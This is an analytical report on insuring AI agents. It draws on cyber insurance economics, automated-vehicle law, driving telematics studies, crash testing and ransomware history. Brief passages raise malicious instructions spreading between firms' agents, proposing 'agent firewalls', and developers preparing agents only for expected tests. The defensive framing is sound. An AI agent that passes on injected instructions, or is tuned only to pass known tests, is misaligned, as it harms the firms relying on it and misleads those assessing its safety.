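Researchers have modeled these incentives mathematically for cyber insurance, and many of the results are discouraging. In *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, each computer user's chance of a loss depends on the user's own security and that of the network. When insurers cannot observe how careful each user is, no stable insurance market exists for most parameter values. Where one does exist, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and the network is less secure than it would be without insurance.

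When insurers in the model instead have perfect information and can enforce a required level of security at no cost, policies cover the whole loss and users are better off. Yet for most parameter values, the network is still less secure than it would be without insurance.

This can happen even though the insurers can see everything, because fear can make uninsured firms unusually careful. A firm that could be ruined by a $1 million loss might spend $120,000 to remove a 10% chance of it, although the expected loss is only $100,000. If the firm can buy full coverage for $100,000, it no longer needs the safeguard, and an insurer that demanded it anyway would lose the firm to a competitor. The firm saves $20,000, but its partners lose the protection the safeguard gave them.

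*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a review of this literature, concludes that in most models insurance does not give users more incentive to protect themselves. Users may buy insurance as a substitute for security. The review suggests there may be a case for fines and rebates, compulsory insurance, or minimum security spending. Some models give better results, especially when insurers can observe and reward each customer's protection.

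A single insurer can also do better than competing ones because it pays for harm on both sides of each connection. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) cites Hofmann's finding that a monopoly insurer could be more efficient than a competitive market, and might achieve the best result for society with imperfect information by charging customers different prices. In *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012), a single insurer that cannot fully observe its customers can sustain a market if everyone has to buy coverage. It covers only part of each loss, which gives customers a reason to protect themselves, and sets higher deductibles for those with more connections. Under the same rules for agents, a payment company that deals with thousands of shops would bear more of its own losses than a shop that deals with three suppliers.

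A monopoly would create other problems, since firms that disliked its prices or safety rules could not go elsewhere. The models also use very simple networks to keep the mathematics manageable, so they cannot be used to predict how much insurance would change the security of real agents. They do show that an accurate premium for each firm is not enough to protect the network.

### Charging for shared dependence

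Insurers can add an accumulation charge to the premium, like the 25% loading in the payments company's example. A flat charge helps the insurer build capital but gives the customer no reason to change its agent. The charge affects behaviour only if it falls when the customer relies less on a supplier that many others use.

Suppose the 1,000 policyholders all rely on one model provider, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs each of them $1 million. If they instead split equally among four providers with the same failure rate, and the failures are independent, the expected total loss stays at $10 million but its standard deviation falls from about $100 million to $50 million. At least one provider then fails in about 4% of years instead of 1%, but the usual loss in those years is $250 million instead of $1 billion.

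If the providers' failures had a correlation of 0.75, similar to that of the forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the standard deviation would fall only to about $90 million. Outages at different companies are probably less correlated than that, but successful attacks on a common weakness may be more correlated. The discount for choosing an uncommon provider should therefore depend on the kind of failure the policy covers.

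To set such a charge, an insurer first has to know what agents depend on, including one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes tracking what share of agents use the same model providers, cloud companies, tools and data sources, and which agents deal with one another and how often. It reports that nobody does this systematically. Many deployers would struggle to provide this information, because they buy agents from vendors that choose the model and may change it.

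A single insurer's map would also cover only its own customers. It might show that 20 of them use the same payment tool, but not that 2,000 policyholders of other insurers do too. Reinsurers and the Lloyd's market could combine such maps, and the paper recommends that both track exposure to AI. It also recommends that risk modellers estimate the losses from specific scenarios, as they already do for cloud outages. The paper's lead author works for AIUC, so its judgement that accumulation risk is currently "low or manageable" deserves some caution until somebody has collected these figures.

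### Stopping a failure from spreading

Insurance prices change firms' behaviour slowly, while a harmful message can cross a network in minutes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests building barriers between firms, including "agent firewalls" that stop malicious instructions from spreading between them. Even an imperfect firewall can end an outbreak. Suppose each compromised agent compromises two others on average, so the outbreak keeps growing. A firewall that blocks 60% of those attempts lowers the average to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents before it dies out. If every firm buys the same firewall, though, an attack that defeats it can get into all of them.

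A company has a clear reason to filter the messages its agents receive, but much less reason to filter the ones they send, since outgoing filters mostly benefit other companies. An insurer could require both filters. This would work best if the largest insurers adopted the rule together, or if well-connected companies refused messages from agents without an outgoing filter.

Circuit breakers would slow or isolate whole groups of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. They could stop a spreading failure that no single firm recognises. But somebody would need the authority to halt agents belonging to different companies, and would sometimes halt them by mistake. A false alarm that stopped 1,000 shops from taking orders for a day would cause losses across all of them, which their insurers might have to pay.

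Hammond and colleagues recommend releasing new models and updates gradually. If a provider first sends a faulty update to 5% of the 1,000 policyholders and discovers the fault before sending it to the rest, 50 of them lose $1 million each, for a total of $50 million instead of $1 billion. Gradual release may be the most effective of these measures against a faulty update, but the model provider has to carry it out, and the deployers' insurers have no contract with the provider. The insurers could offer lower premiums to customers that wait before installing updates or whose providers release them in stages.

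Testing would show which barriers work, but most red teams attack one agent at a time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for test environments in which many agents interact, and guesses that no more than fifty people worldwide study multi-agent failures full-time. Insurers would benefit from more of this research, but an insurer that paid for it alone would also help its competitors.

### What an exclusion does

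According to the paper, insurers currently manage accumulation risk mainly by keeping policy limits low and excluding large failures of model providers. The paper recommends excluding upstream failures that insurers cannot yet afford to cover. The table shows the results of the example's shared failure under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Insurer pays | The 1,000 firms bear | Total loss |
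|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full coverage | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Policy limit of $100,000 | $100 million | $900 million | $1 billion |
| Exclusion of model failures | Nothing | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Exclusion, with the update reaching only 5% of firms | Nothing | $50 million | $50 million |

The exclusion keeps the insurer solvent, which matters to customers with other claims, but the firms lose just as much as before. Only the gradual release reduces the total loss. An exclusion may encourage some firms to arrange a backup or limit what their agents can do. But the firms cannot repair the model, and their contract with the provider may limit how much compensation they can recover. The exclusion also removes the insurer's financial reason to investigate the provider or press it for safer updates.

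Applying the exclusion fairly would be difficult too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests limiting it to a specific cause, such as false statements that originate in the underlying model. An adjuster would have to rerun the prompt on the model alone and check the deployer's instructions, any extra training data, and the documents the agent consulted. If the model makes a false statement only when it reads a shop's badly written refund policy, both the model and the shop have contributed to the error. The rerun may be impossible if the provider has since retired the model.

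### Could approved lists make agents more alike?

An insurer might try to lower its risk by covering only agents that run on approved models or use approved safeguards. This could make each agent safer but the group more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 firms use many unrelated models, and each firm has an independent 2% chance of losing $1 million. Their insurers then approve only the safest model, which has a 1% chance of causing that loss at every firm at once. The expected total loss falls from $20 million to $10 million, but its standard deviation rises from about $4 million to about $100 million.

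Approving several leading models would reduce the risk of agents failing together less than it seems if insurers chose the models by accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies develop them.

An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms will want them to use a variety of models, because it has to pay for shared failures. But if 50 insurers cover 20 firms each, a shared failure costs each insurer only $20 million. Each may sensibly prefer the safest model for its own customers, and then all 1,000 firms end up using the same one. A reinsurer that covered many of these insurers would have more reason to object.

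Uniformity can also help, because a provider can repair a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas 20 different models may need 20 repairs. The danger depends on what the list contains. A spending cap enforced by the payment system works whichever model an agent uses, so requiring one need not make the agents' judgement any more alike. The objection is much stronger against a list of named models, or a rule that every customer must use the same AI system to check its agents.

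There is no evidence yet that insurers' lists have changed which models firms choose, and the market became concentrated without them. If such lists become common, an insurer could limit the share of its policies that depend on any one model. It would then have to turn away some firms that use the model it considers safest, or ask them to use one it trusts less.

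## Has insurance made vehicles and other machines safer?

Insurers have not covered AI agents long enough to show whether coverage reduces losses, but they have covered cars for more than a century. They have also paid for safety research on electrical goods and given doctors access to their claim files. Automated vehicles are the closest comparison to AI agents, because a machine makes the decision that leads to the accident.

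### When the insurer pays first

Suppose an automated van is driving itself in Britain when it hits a cyclist, whose injuries are worth £100,000 in damages. Normally, the cyclist would have to prove that the driver was careless, but nobody was driving. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the van's insurer pay. The cyclist has to show only that the van was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. If the cyclist was 20% to blame, the insurer pays £80,000.

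The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as another driver or the van's manufacturer. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* calls this "victim-first, recovery later". The insurer cannot use the policy's wording to avoid paying the cyclist, even if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or ignored an update that was obviously critical to safety. In those cases, the policy may exclude the owner's own injuries and let the insurer recover from the owner what it paid the cyclist.

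A similar rule for AI agents would make the shop's insurer pay the small traders and then pursue the model provider. The insurer would be relying on the traders' rights, so a cap on claims in the shop's contract with the provider should not limit its claim. But the Act covers only death, injury and property damage, whereas agents mostly cause financial losses. The insurer also could not recover anything unless the law made the provider liable to the traders.

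The rule gives manufacturers a reason to build safer vehicles only if insurers can recover their payouts, which requires the vehicle's records. According to Hogan Lovells, an insurer will want to know whether the automated system was on, whether it asked a person to take over, and how the vehicle responded. The Law Commissions, which advise on reforming British law, recommended a legal duty to give insurers this data when a claim depends on it. They also proposed keeping the data for 39 months, to cover the three years an injured person has to sue and three months to retrieve the records. The government accepted the duty in principle but has not decided how to impose it.

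Insurers will still have to pay victims directly under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) explains. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) expects the Act to come fully into force from late 2027. Applications for a pilot scheme opened only in May 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the duty to pay affects accidents. Regulators will set the safety standard, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) describes draft principles that require authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

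American states set their own rules. California requires a company that tests automated vehicles to show, through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds, that it can pay $5 million in damages. With a surety bond, a guarantor pays the victim and then demands the money back from the company. The company therefore keeps its full incentive to avoid accidents, but the guarantor cares mainly about whether the company can repay it. The $5 million requirement is the same for careful and careless companies. It protects victims up to that amount, but any pressure to improve the vehicles has to come from an insurer's prices and conditions, which a company that uses its own funds never faces.

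### Claims against Waymo

Insurance records can at least show how safe an automated vehicle is. In 2023 the robotaxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel (Waymo, 2023). The figures for human drivers came from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles between 2016 and 2021, adjusted for mileage and ZIP code. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims per mile and no injury claims (Insurance Journal, 2023).

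The human drivers averaged 1.11 injury claims per million miles, so about four would have been expected over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been only as safe as those drivers, the chance of seeing no injury claims would have been less than 2%. A second study by the two companies, released in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. It counted two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with about 78.

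Claims are in some ways a better measure than police reports, because people report more accidents to insurers and insurers record them more consistently. However, matching by ZIP code does not fully account for differences in roads or times of day, and Waymo stands to benefit from a favorable result. The difference in the second study is probably too large for these problems to explain.

Neither study shows that insurance made the cars safer, because both compare insured machines with insured human drivers. They do show that an insurer can measure a machine's safety if it has a long safety record for the people the machine replaces. An insurer comparing AI agents that handle refunds with human clerks would first need to know how often the clerks make mistakes, and few shops have any reason to report that.

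### Drivers who let their insurer watch

Human drivers provide better evidence about the effect of insurance itself. Under usage-based insurance, a device or phone app records how a customer drives, and the insurer adjusts the premium accordingly. One in four American drivers now opts in, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026).

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large American car insurer from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a device that tracked their mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking for up to six months. Those who did got an immediate discount of about 5%, and a good driving score lowered their premium at later renewals.

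During the first six months, the average customer made about 0.05 claims, and monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims per driver than similar unmonitored drivers. Part of this gap arose because safer drivers were more willing to let the insurer watch them. To separate this selection effect from changes in driving, Jin and Vasserman followed the same drivers after the monitoring ended. Their claims then rose by 0.009 per driver relative to unmonitored drivers. Better driving therefore explains about 64% of the original gap (0.009 ÷ 0.014), and selection explains the rest. Monitored drivers used the device for only 142 days on average. Adjusting for this, Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would make a driver about 30% safer.

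The effect is large and appears in real insurance claims, but it ended when the monitoring ended. Jin and Vasserman had no claims from before the customers joined, and they could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone was watching. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, which was voluntary, and volunteers may find it easier than other people to drive more safely.

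The scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. Over the next six months, the best-scoring fifth of drivers had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. An insurer of AI agents would need a test that predicts claims this well to keep its careful customers.

Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule that forced the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors. In the simulation, the insurer offered less for the data, fewer drivers joined the monitoring program, and customers as a whole were worse off. This is a reason to be cautious about sharing telemetry on individual deployers, but a weaker objection to a shared database of past incidents.

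*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) used daily driving records from a major American insurer. Customers braked hard 21% less often after six months of monitoring, but they drove just as far. They improved more in states with higher premiums, which suggests that financial incentives affected their driving, although those states also have different liability laws. This study also lacked records from before the monitoring began.

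A randomised trial avoids selection bias. In *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) monitored drivers through a phone app for six weeks, then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for 12 weeks. One group got neither feedback nor a reward. The other three received weekly scores by text message and could earn up to $100 for safe driving, and two of them also had weekly goals.

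Compared with the first group, the other three spent 11% to 13% less time speeding, braked hard 16% to 21% less often, and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. The goals made little difference. The app recorded all four groups, so the improvement must have come from the feedback, the money or both, rather than from being watched. An earlier, smaller trial, *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021), improved drivers' overall scores but, as Ebert and colleagues note, not their speeding, braking or acceleration taken separately.

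None of the groups used their phones less. Ebert blames the app's generous scoring, which in effect gave the average driver an "A" for phone use even though that driver handled a phone 6% of the time. Similarly, if an insurer scores AI agents and the score hardly penalises a dangerous habit, customers will probably work on fixing other habits instead.

Most of the improvement lasted for six weeks after the feedback and rewards ended. This seems to conflict with Jin and Vasserman's result, but six weeks is a short time, and the app was still recording the drivers then, whereas Jin and Vasserman's drivers were no longer being observed.

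The trial measured driving habits and did not use insurance claims. In a survey at the end of the 12 weeks, about 5% of drivers in every group said they had been in a crash during the study. The trial was too small to detect a realistic fall in crashes, so the similar rates do not show that the programme failed. Ebert estimates that enrolling every American driver could prevent 300,000 crashes a year, but this assumes that better habits lead to fewer crashes, which the trial could not test.

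### Compulsory insurance and road deaths

Research on monitoring compares one kind of insurance with another, while studies of compulsory motor insurance test whether having insurance at all makes people drive less carefully.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, examined American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. The laws' direct effect on road deaths was unclear. The main estimate showed a small fall in deaths, and an estimate using only the years close to each law's adoption showed a rise, but neither was statistically significant.

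Comparing road deaths with the share of uninsured drivers could mislead, because people may be more likely to buy insurance where roads are dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia therefore looked only at changes in coverage that resulted from the new laws, a method called instrumental variables. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased road deaths by about 2%. They attribute this to moral hazard among drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it.

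At that rate, the laws should have increased deaths by about 5% (2.4 × 2%), yet the direct comparison did not find a clear increase. The figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976, so the two calculations cover different years, which may explain some of the difference. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal, but that should have reduced both estimates, so it does not explain why they differ. The 2% figure is a reason to worry that the effect could be substantial.

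Other research is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia cite a 2001 study that found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on deaths. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where the law required more coverage. This association may not be causal, because states that raise their minimums may differ in other ways.

Limiting liability may be dangerous too. Some states adopted "no-fault" systems, in which drivers claim on their own insurance and have less right to sue each other. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these limits increased deaths by about 6%, though earlier studies were split between an increase, a decrease and no clear effect.

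These results fit the earlier example of the firm with $1 million in assets, which had even less reason to buy a safeguard once it had compulsory coverage at a fixed price. Moral hazard might be worse for AI agents than for cars. A reckless driver can be hurt in the crash, whereas a company whose agent loses other people's money may suffer very little if its insurer pays. Compulsory insurance may still be worthwhile because it provides compensation, which, as Cohen and Dehejia emphasise, a count of road deaths leaves out.

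### Laboratories, crash tests and claim files

Insurers have also worked together on safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends three such efforts as models for AI. Its case for them is brief, and its lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers copied these efforts.

The oldest example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which fire insurers began to support in 1894, when faulty wiring and appliances were a new cause of fires. UL tested electrical products, wrote standards for them and let manufacturers put its label on products that passed. Shops and local inspectors came to expect the label, so it influenced even manufacturers that had no dealings with the insurers.

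Electrical products became much safer over the following decades, and UL's tests very likely helped. But in the same period, many cities adopted the National Electrical Code, and manufacturers learned to make better insulation and fuses. Insurers also helped develop the Code, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of UL's labels. A fair test would compare similar towns with and without UL-approved products, but the early fire records are a poor basis for that comparison.

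The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety offers clearer evidence. American insurers founded it in 1959 and still fund it. Since 1995 it has crashed new cars into barriers and published ratings from "good" to "poor". The institute estimates that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Part of that difference may be because careful people choose safer cars. Federal safety standards, wider use of seat belts and campaigns against drunk driving also reduced road deaths. The government has published its own crash ratings since the late 1970s.

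In 2012 the Institute added a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and many manufacturers then strengthened their cars. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Seat belts and federal standards cannot explain a difference between the two sides of the same car, so the test almost certainly caused the redesign. It also led some manufacturers to strengthen only the side they expected the Institute to test.

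In the third example, insurers shared malpractice claims with the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which began studying them in the mid-1980s. About a third of the first 1,541 claims involved breathing problems, and better monitoring might have prevented many of these problems. Anaesthesia became much safer in the same period, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the project with helping to "drive a sharp reduction in fatalities".

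The timing makes it hard to give the project most of the credit. The Society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published its main findings. Devices that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood were already spreading through hospitals, and drugs and training were improving. It is hard to prove that even the devices helped. A trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without such a device, and found no significant difference in deaths or complications. Deaths caused by anaesthesia were so rare by then that a trial of this size could easily have missed a real benefit.

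Claim files also describe the operations that went wrong without counting the ones that went well, so doctors could learn from them which mistakes caused the most harm, but not how often those mistakes occurred. A database of AI incidents would have the same weakness.

### Which evidence is strongest?

The table ranks the evidence by how well it separates the effect of insurance, or of a tool that insurers use, from other causes.

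| Evidence | What it compares | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ebert and colleagues' trial | Random groups with and without feedback and rewards | Whether crashes fall, and whether a real insurer's discount works as well |
| Jin and Vasserman's claims data | The same drivers during and after monitoring, relative to unmonitored drivers | Whether drivers who refuse monitoring would improve |
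| Cohen and Dehejia's study of state laws | Deaths before and after insurance became compulsory | Whether the laws affected deaths in other ways |
| The Institute's passenger-side tests | Two sides of the same cars | How many deaths the tests prevented |
| Anaesthesia claims and UL | Safety before and after the insurers' work | How much of the improvement would have happened anyway |
| Waymo and Swiss Re's studies | A machine and human drivers, all insured | Whether insurance had any effect |

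In the two strongest studies, which tested monitoring and rewards, people drove more safely. The best evidence on insurance without monitoring is less reliable, but it suggests that such insurance makes people drive less safely. Together, these findings suggest that only requiring deployers to buy coverage could make them less careful, and that insurers would have to observe and reward precautions to reverse this. Jin and Vasserman's result also suggests that insurers would have to keep observing, because a deployer might turn off an agent's costly safeguard after an inspection, much as the monitored drivers went back to their old habits.

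### What cars have that agents may lack

Car insurers can count both accidents and miles. Jin and Vasserman measured the change in claims across hundreds of thousands of drivers. At about 0.05 claims per driver every six months, an insurer would need roughly 5,000 drivers in each group it compares to have a good chance of detecting a 23% fall in claims within six months. An insurer of AI agents may need years to collect that many comparable policies.

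An insurer can learn faster from smaller, more frequent events. The drivers in Ebert and colleagues' trial braked hard about nine times every 100 miles, while the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data made a liability claim only once in ten years. For the shop's agent, the insurer could use the share of refunds that employees reverse, which the software could record automatically. But the insurer would still have to show that reversals predict expensive failures, as the driving scores predicted claims. Some failures will also go uncounted because, unlike a crash, they leave no obvious damage.

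Cars also change slowly. A model may stay in production for several years and on the road for another decade or more, so its crash rating remains useful for a long time, whereas an agent can change overnight. Automated vehicles present some of the same difficulty, because their software changes while insurers are still collecting claims. The British Act partly addresses this by making owners responsible for installing critical updates. That rule would work for a shop that controls its own software, but many deployers cannot delay or refuse a provider's update.

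Common tests work well for cars because people in different cars need protection from much the same collisions. Agents do many different jobs, and a test for handling refunds reveals little about an agent that writes software. Within one job, though, agents are easier to test than cars, because a tester can run copies of an agent through thousands of complaints at little cost, while the Institute destroys a car in every crash test. The passenger-side results suggest that insurers should keep some of the test complaints secret and change them often, because developers may otherwise prepare their agents only for the cases they expect.

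It also matters whether the policyholder can change how the machine behaves. A monitored driver who hears a warning can brake more gently next time, but a shop that uses an AI agent cannot retrain the agent's model. A public rating could put pressure on model providers directly, as crash ratings do on car manufacturers, and there are few enough providers for this to be practical.

Car insurers rarely have to worry about someone studying a safety feature to defeat it. Fraudsters and hackers do this to AI agents, and to the software that cyber insurers have covered for more than two decades.

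## What does the record of cyber insurance show?

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacked, leaking or broken computer systems, is the closest software precedent for insuring AI agents. Like insurers of AI agents, cyber insurers started with few records of past losses and cover threats that keep changing. Their customers also share suppliers, so a flaw in Windows or a fault in Amazon's cloud can hit firms in many countries and industries at once.

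In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to find out which precautions work, then reward customers for adopting them. Insurers could also revise their terms every year, much faster than a government can revise a regulation. The officials' hopes were not met, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by Schwarcz, a scholar of insurance law, and Wolff, a scholar of cyber security policy.

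### From audits to scans

Woods and Wolff (2024), in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, divide the market's development into three periods. In the first, from 1997 to 2006, insurers had almost no data. To price attacks that knock a website offline, AIG asked technology managers how such an attack would compare with a fire. An AIG executive later called the answer "a complete guess". But insurers had few customers and could examine them closely. AIG gave customers with a security certificate a 25% discount on their premiums, and the broker InsureTrust tested its clients' networks and advised them on how to rebuild those networks. AIG's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was reportedly only 11%.

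In the second period, from 2007 to 2017, most American states required companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data. Victims sued, and large companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. Many insurers replaced their audits with questionnaires.

The third period began in 2018, when ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, became the largest source of claims. It hit businesses of every size, and most insurers had not foreseen it. The median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers rose from about a quarter in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2021, despite steep price increases that year. A survey by BaFin, the German financial supervisor, found that the loss ratio had risen from 9.3% to 67.5% by 2020.

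Insurers then began to demand multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and software that detects intruders on each device. Some hired specialist firms that need only a customer's email domain to scan its systems from the internet. Others partnered with cloud companies, which can see a customer's settings directly.

### Why insurers asked for so little

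A company can truthfully answer on an insurer's questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Many insurers that now have data collected automatically still send questionnaires. Woods and Wolff suggest that written answers may be more useful in disputes over claims, so a form that predicts attacks poorly may still help an insurer deny a claim.

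Competition also discouraged closer checks. In the second period, new insurers entered a profitable market, and firms bought from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and the fewest requirements. An invented example shows why an insurer might have accepted this. A firm pays $10,000 a year for coverage against a $400,000 ransomware loss, and a yearly inspection costing $2,500 would halve the chance of that loss.

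| Chance of an attack | Expected claims | Loss ratio | Saving from the inspection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | $2,000 | 20% | $1,000 |
| 2% | $8,000 | 80% | $4,000 |

When attacks are rare, inspecting a customer's security costs an insurer more than it saves, so skipping the inspection is sensible. When attacks become four times as common, the inspection is worth paying for, but the insurer has no inspectors and its customers have weak defences. After the losses of 2020, one insurer rewrote its approach to ransomware but admitted that the new version came "from my understanding and not from real data".

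*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor authentication would have spread sooner and limited the surge. A common minimum would have stopped customers from moving to a laxer insurer. But someone would have had to choose the right requirement before the attacks, and almost no insurers foresaw them.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, attributing the spread of multi-factor authentication to their nervousness in the 2010s. That timing does not fit well with Woods and Wolff's account, in which coverage was cheap and insurers required little for most of the decade. Insurers probably helped make multi-factor authentication standard, but mostly after they had lost money.

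### Lawyers and missing evidence

Insurers had more influence on what companies did after a breach. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which Schwarcz and Wolff cite, put a breached firm's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notifying people. Some insurers found that involving a lawyer early was the best way to reduce the cost of lawsuits.

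American law usually keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, and this protection can extend to an investigator the lawyer hires. The lawyer therefore has a reason to control the investigation and keep damaging findings out of any written report. Trout objected that the policyholder then learns less about what went wrong. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the insurer also learns less. The insurer's own claim files may not show which safeguards the victim had, because the lawyers it supplied did not want anyone to record them. An insurer that cannot compare victims with and without a safeguard cannot tell how large a discount the safeguard deserves.

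Confidentiality is useful because a company might not investigate if it expects the report to be used against it in court. But an insurer needs only a few facts to improve its prices, such as which safeguards were on. A law could protect those facts when a company reports them to a shared database.

When an AI agent fails, some of the evidence exists before any lawyer is involved. If the shop's refund agent sends $3 million to the wrong people, its logs record which tools it used and whether the spending cap was on. Sending existing records to a lawyer does not normally make them confidential, so the traders could still demand them in court. The shop would therefore lose little by sharing the logs with its insurer. An investigator's opinion on why the agent failed could still stay confidential.

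### Does insurance encourage extortion?

Many cyber policies reimburse ransoms, which may make extortion more profitable. Suppose criminals demand $1 million from a firm whose insurer would otherwise pay $2 million to restore the firm's systems. The insurer saves $1 million by paying the ransom. If the ransom finances later attacks that cost $3 million, an insurer with 5% of the market would bear about $150,000 of that. It still gains by paying, while the victims and other insurers bear the rest.

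An uninsured firm would make the same comparison and would also pay if it had the money, so insurance makes the most difference when the firm doesn't have it. A firm with $300,000 in cash cannot pay $1 million, but its insurer can, and criminals who find a copy of the policy can base their demand on what it covers. Insurance may also reduce extortion if the insurer requires good backups, because a firm that can restore its files cheaply has less reason to pay.

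Ransoms grew steeply in the third period, according to figures from Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs. Insurance was not necessarily the cause, since the gangs may have become better at choosing and pressuring their victims. According to Woods and Wolff, the gangs attacked large and small organisations alike. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of small and medium-sized businesses worldwide have cyber insurance. Most small victims were therefore probably uninsured, so gangs are unlikely to have chosen them for their policies. Insurance could still have raised the ransoms that insured victims paid.

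### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about AI

Supporters of AI liability expect it to make companies more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that companies will insure against the liability, so its effect on safety will depend on insurers' prices and conditions. They expect insurers to fail to make AI safer, for much the same reasons that they failed to improve cyber security.

Their argument starts with the lack of good data on AI failures. Companies have little reason to report these failures, so the public learns mainly of those that end in visible harm or a lawsuit. A victim may not know AI was involved, for instance if a criminal used it to write the malware. Past incidents also become a poor guide to future ones as models change and people use them for new tasks.

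Insurers will also have difficulty assessing AI systems, because few employ people who can examine them, and brokers and customers will push for a quick, undemanding process. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most cyber insurers responded to the same pressures by basing premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. Such prices can keep an insurer solvent, but a customer can't lower its premium by improving its security.

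Even an insurer with good access would not know what to require, because experts agree on little beyond audits, testing and transparency. Many customers also depend on the same few models, which adds the risk of a loss too large to cover. Insurers will probably respond with exclusions and low limits, as they did in cyber insurance.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will reduce their customers' liability without reducing the danger. For example, an insurer might send in lawyers after an accident, or require safeguards that impress a court but do not prevent harm. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of relying on insurers. California passed the first American law on reporting data breaches in 2002, but Congress did not require broader reporting of cyber incidents until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff blame part of that delay on the belief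 that insurers would collect the data.

They allow for exceptions, since crashes of automated vehicles are visible and frequent enough for insurers to model, and guarantees of performance on a narrow task have worked for years. But they expect the argument to hold for agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money incorrectly.

The argument is convincing about prices, but it assumes that insurers still assess customers as they did when they relied on questionnaires. Some insurers now get better information from scans and cloud partnerships, though Pain and Romanosky accept that insurers still struggle to tell customers' risks apart. Their admission is more credible because their report comes from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, and is otherwise favourable to cyber insurance.

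The case for regulation instead of insurance is weaker. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards. Their most convincing proposal, compulsory reporting, would also help insurers, and they say earlier reporting would have made cyber insurance stronger. In a reply for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout agrees with them about disclosure rules.

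### The loss ratios of good and bad insurers

If some insurers are much better than others at choosing customers or preventing attacks, their loss ratios should be lower year after year. The table shows five of the large American cyber insurers that Woods and Wolff list.

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hartford Fire | 16.4% | 31.6% | 25.4% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
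| Beazley | 7.8% | 22.0% | 47.9% | 38.7% | 19.6% |
| AIG | 36.1% | 55.4% | 100.6% | 130.6% | 47.6% |
| Axis Capital | 7.1% | 18.5% | 46.2% | 105.2% | 85.9% |
| Liberty Mutual | 63.2% | 38.9% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 95.2% |

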